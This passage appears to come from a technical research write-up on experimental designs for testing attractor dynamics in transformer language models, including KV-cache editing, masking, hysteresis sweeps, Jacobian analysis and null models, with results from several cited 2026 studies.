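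The reverse experiment changes a token and restores the original activations. Restoring every key and value at that position guarantees the original result, because the token affects later positions only through those keys and values, so this version only tests whether the code works. A more informative version restores just the variables that supposedly hold the state, such as a few directions at one layer. If those variables determine what happens next, the run should continue as though the token had never changed.

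Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, came close to the first half of this design. They prompted Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they raised the activation of a single MLP neuron just before the answer, it answered 15. Both answers begin with the token "1", so the preceding text was the same in both runs when the model produced the second digit, and the edit had already ended. Yet the log-odds of 7 over 5 were 0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one.

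In Huang and Liu's experiment, the effect of an edit outlasted the edit because the cache had stored it, although such persistence looks like an attractor. The edit had changed the keys and values stored for one position in the last six layers. When Huang and Liu swapped all of those entries between the runs, the answers swapped too. Swapping the entries at the preceding position, which the edit had not changed, had no effect.

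They had selected this prompt because the answer switched, and the answers were nearly tied before the edit. On a second prompt, where 17 was far ahead, a slightly larger edit lowered the log-odds only from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17.

When the tokens are forced, a disturbance in an ordinary transformer can have a lasting effect only by being stored. A change in the output of layer 10 can affect later positions only from layer 11 upwards, and no path leads back down. Later positions can pass the disturbance on, but it moves up at least one layer each time, so this can happen only a limited number of times. A self-sustaining state needs a route from the output back to the bottom of the network. A generated token that is fed back as input provides one, as do Jones's averaged embedding and the loop of a looped transformer.

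The "attractors" prediction for forced tokens can therefore hold only in a model with such a loop, where supplying the same prompt at every step is equivalent to forcing the tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the useful comparison is between forced and free continuations. If an effect remains after a cache rebuild only when the model has written its own tokens, any attractor is in the text.

### Stored values and restored values

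A cached key or value does not change after the model computes it. If someone adds 0.3 to a cached number, it is still 0.3 too high a thousand tokens later. An attractor would reduce the error. A line attractor also keeps changes, but only along the line, whereas the cache keeps changes in every direction.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers a model by editing the cached keys and values once, at one position, after the model has read the prompt. The edit continues to influence the tokens that follow.

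Storage can also make it seem that steering has left the model in a new state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept while it processed a fixed first turn of conversation. They then removed the steering vector and asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. When the context included a document explaining how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after steering and 0.8% without it. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

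The text was the same in both conditions. Rebuilding the cache from that text without steering would reproduce the unsteered run, so only the stored keys and values could have carried the information. Behaviour that continues after steering stops is therefore evidence of an attractor only if it also continues after the cache is cleared.

An experimenter can clear a cache more or less thoroughly.

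| Operation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mask a position, so that attention gives it no weight | Direct access to its entries | Later entries computed while it was visible |
| Overwrite its entries with those from another run | The old entries | The same later entries |
| Mask it and recompute all later entries | Its direct and indirect effects on activations | Words that the model has written since |
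| Discard the whole cache and recompute it from the text | Every edit to activations | The text, including any words that an edit caused |

Recomputing everything is safe as a control, since Qasim and colleagues got the same tokens with and without a cache.

Partial cache edits are riskier. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), joining separately built caches without correcting the token positions lowered accuracy from 84% to 78%. Adding a vector to cached values can also create a state that no text could produce, according to the same paper. Copying entries from a real run into the same positions reduces both problems.

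### Removing the context that favours one state

Suppose a prompt has put a model into one of two proposed states. The experimenter removes the part of the context that favours that state, or replaces it with a part that favours the other, and measures whether later activations stay near the old state or move. A fresh run with the new context shows where the activations would be if the input determines them. The rest of the context can stay, since Khona and Fiete allow constant input that favours neither state. As a control, the experimenter removes the same number of neutral tokens in a separate run.

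In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives when an experimenter only masks the relevant text. They gave three models histories in which a later record updated an earlier one. In one example, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the comic-book character Abe Sapien. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers masked the old records and asked about the earlier situation, such as who employed the original creator.

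With the old records masked, Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of these questions correctly, compared with 88% with nothing masked. When the researchers also recomputed the later entries at the same positions, accuracy fell to 33%. The same step lowered accuracy by 20 and 38 percentage points in the other two models. Moving the existing entries to close the positional gap, without recomputing them, changed accuracy by about one point at most. A prompt's continued influence after masking is therefore weak evidence that a state sustains itself.

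This test is simple in a looped transformer because the prompt is separate from the state, so the experimenter can replace one and keep the other, as in the maze experiments.

In an ordinary transformer, recomputing the whole cache does not remove the text written under the prompt's influence. The experimenter could delete the prompt, keep only the last 200 tokens, recompute the cache, let the model write 200 more, and repeat. After one round, no token from the original window is left. If the state lasts for twenty rounds, the model is regenerating it in its own text. Changing a few words in one round would show whether later rounds correct the change or copy it.

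### Graded pushes in the full space

A single successful push gives little information about the shape of a basin. The experimenter should displace the state by a series of distances, from about 1% to 150% of the distance between the proposed states, both along the proposed set and across it. Under the tanh rule, the state returns to −0.96 after a push of 0.9 from the lower state, but settles at 0.96 after a push of 1.0. Under a driven contraction, the effects of both pushes decay.

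The experiment should measure the absolute distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at every later step, across all positions and dimensions in the state. Dividing this distance by the length of the stream is also useful, but the result can fall just because the stream grows. For a line attractor, pushes along the line should last and add up while pushes across it fade, as Vinograd and colleagues found in the mouse hypothalamus. They also found that the response grew with laser power and that pulses 8 seconds apart still accumulated.

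The model's output is a poor substitute for measuring distance. As Huang and Liu strengthened their edit, the log-odds changed gradually, but the answer jumped from 17 to 15 between 87.5% and 100% of full strength. Any model's top choice will jump at some point as the log-odds shift from one answer to another, whether or not there is a boundary between basins.

Control pushes should have the same length as the push being tested and go in random directions, or along the difference between two unrelated activations. Matching single neurons takes more care, because the vector a neuron adds to the stream depends on how active it is as well as on its output weights. Huang and Liu first compared their neuron with 100 others that had output weights of similar size. To account for activity, they also included a control neuron edited so that it added a vector of the same size as their neuron's.

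Perturbing activations by graded amounts cannot distinguish attractor dynamics across the layers of an ordinary transformer from a saturating feedforward map, because a stack of layers is a feedforward map. These perturbations can show at most that states converge on separate paths over the remaining layers.

### Many starting states

If a system has several attractors, runs with the same input can end in different states depending on where they start. To map the basins, the experimenter would run the loop from thousands of starting states, including random vectors, real activations from other texts and points between the proposed states. The experimenter would draw the basin boundaries from half of the runs, then use them to predict where the other half end. These predictions should be more accurate than always guessing the most common endpoint.

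Jones mapped where the loop ended across one region of settings, each combining a steering strength with a temperature (how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens). A map from a single start shows only one endpoint per setting, so Jones added three maps from other starts and four more in which each run began from the final state at a neighbouring setting. At 9,675 of the 49,152 settings, the loop could end in either of two families of states.

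Jones also proved that two attractors coexist at one setting. One is a loop of two states whose top tokens spell "is it" repeatedly. The other has three states, whose top tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence". The proof used interval arithmetic, which tracks strict bounds on every rounding error. A pretrained language model in a loop with constant input can therefore have more than one attractor in the strict sense. The proof covers only extremely small neighbourhoods, so evidence about the size of the basins still comes from the maps.

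Endpoints should be grouped by state rather than by text. In 65 of one set of 182 chaotic loops, the top token repeated exactly for all 2,000 recorded steps, although the underlying state never repeated. Runs also need to be long, because some loops that seemed chaotic settled into a repeating cycle only after tens of thousands of steps.

When a change in settings makes an attracting loop disappear, the state still slows down near where the loop used to be. Before running the test trajectories, Jones also used the model's derivatives to forecast how many steps the state would take to pass through this region. Of the 48 forecasts, 42 were within one step, where a step is one trip round the old loop, and the other six were off by 3% to 5%.

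### Sweeping an input up and down

A hysteresis experiment tests for several attractors without perturbing the state directly. The experimenter slowly raises an input, lowers it again, and compares the states at the same input value on the way up and on the way down.

In the rule x′ = tanh(2x + u), every resting state satisfies u = artanh(x) − 2x, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The lower attractor disappears when the rule's slope there, 2(1 − x²), reaches 1, at x ≈ −0.71 and u ≈ 0.53. The table shows a state that starts at −0.96 and settles fully at each value of u. It also shows the driven rule and a stored-context system that outputs the average of all inputs so far.

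| Input u | Bistable, tanh(2x + u) | Driven, 0.5x + u | Average of stored inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.93 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.87 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.26 |

The bistable state flips once u passes 0.53 and stays flipped when u returns to zero. It flips back only if u falls below −0.53. The driven system returns to its starting state when u returns to zero. The stored average, like the bistable state, does not return, although it has no feedback. To tell the two apart, the experimenter must delete the earlier inputs and check whether the state still differs from where it started. An ordinary transformer is prone to falsely appearing bistable because earlier values of u stay in the context within a single conversation.

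The speed of the sweep also matters. If u changes by 0.1 per step and the experimenter doesn't wait for the state to settle, the driven state lags 0.4 below its resting value as u rises and 0.4 above it as u falls. That gap of 0.8 looks like hysteresis, but it shrinks to 0.08 when the sweep is ten times slower. The gap in a bistable system remains however slow the sweep is.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows that lag can easily produce a loop. It gave a language-model agent an explicit mood variable and measured the area between the paths the variable followed as it fell and recovered. The area was zero with no memory, 4.36 with simple lag and 21.19 with the most inertia.

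A sweep that raises the input too quickly will also record the switch at an input above 0.53, because the state needs time to cross zero. Starting from −0.87, the bistable state takes 11 steps to cross at u = 0.6 and about 40 at u = 0.54. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) makes the same point about a simulated decision model. It adds that a system with several resting states may not show visible hysteresis, because the sweep must also move the system from one to another and back.

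In a looped transformer, u could be a gradual blend from one prompt's embedding to another's, with each run starting from the previous run's final state. Starting every run from the same state should remove the gap. Shi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on puzzle-solving models, but they switched the input and then restored it instead of sweeping it. The models' final state depended on which puzzle input they had received before.

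Jones comes close to such an experiment, using steering strength as the input. At one temperature, Jones followed a repeating six-state loop as the strength changed and found that its branch was S-shaped. One version of the loop attracts nearby states up to a strength of 0.072992, where it vanishes. A second version exists down to 0.072793, and both attract between 0.072907 and 0.072992. During a slow sweep, the state could therefore leave the two versions at different strengths, though the range where both attract is only about 0.1% of the strength itself. The two main families of loops coexist over a much wider range, so they would be easier to test.

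*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also reports hysteresis, but in weights instead of activations. Models trained at one setting and then a second had worse logic scores than models trained only at the second. Training changes the update rule itself, and the models trained at both settings also trained for twice as many steps.

### Local contraction from Jacobians

The Jacobian describes the effect of very small perturbations in every direction. For a stored value it is exactly 1, because a change to the value neither shrinks nor grows.

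For a loop, an experimenter can find a resting state or cycle, multiply the Jacobians of all its steps, and check whether every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below 1. The next step is to look for an unstable state between the proposed attractors. For a stack of different layers, the largest singular value of the product is more useful because it measures the greatest stretching in any direction. The full matrix is too large to compute for a long text, but automatic differentiation can compute the stretching along chosen directions and so help find the one that stretches most.

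The steps must be multiplied together before their stretching is measured. Jones found that a single step stretched its most sensitive direction about 13-fold at a typical periodic setting, even though these loops contract overall. The next step usually stretches that direction much less. Estimates of the long-run rate of separation based on blocks of one, two or four steps had the right sign in only 13 of 24 sampled settings, compared with 22 for blocks of 16 steps.

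The proof of coexisting attractors had the same difficulty. The bounds on stretching were too large to prove attraction after one or two trips round each loop, but after eight trips they were 0.000000019 for the two-state loop and 0.0011 for the three-state loop. As a control, the experimenter should apply a few small pushes and confirm that they shrink or grow as the Jacobian predicts.

### Null models

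Each test also needs a control in which the effect should be absent. To learn whether training produces the effect, the experimenter can repeat the test on a model with the same architecture but random weights. The random model's residual stream may grow at a different rate, so the experimenter should rescale each layer's output to match the trained model's growth.

Experimenters can test whether recovery is specific to states that text produces by starting from synthetic activations, such as the norm-matched, shuffled and Gaussian ones in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. If real activations lie in attracting states, synthetic activations that start in the same basins should get closer to them in absolute distance, not just show similar norm growth.

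The null model for norm growth needs no retraining. The experimenter records what every layer adds to the stream in the undisturbed run, then adds the same vectors to the disturbed stream. Because no layer can respond to the displacement, the displacement keeps its absolute size but shrinks relative to the growing stream. Only a faster drop in relative size than in this null run is evidence of correction.

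The size of this effect depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jones found that a change to the fed-back vector grew at nearly the same rate as the stream. In Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew much faster, so the change became a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

Random directions are a simple null model for any claim about a concept. Jones steered the loop with a vector for philosophy, built from the difference between philosophical and neutral sentences, and the loop was chaotic in 6.8% of settings. With three random vectors of the same length, it was chaotic in 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% of settings. The direction affected which texts the loop repeated, but chaos did not depend on the concept.
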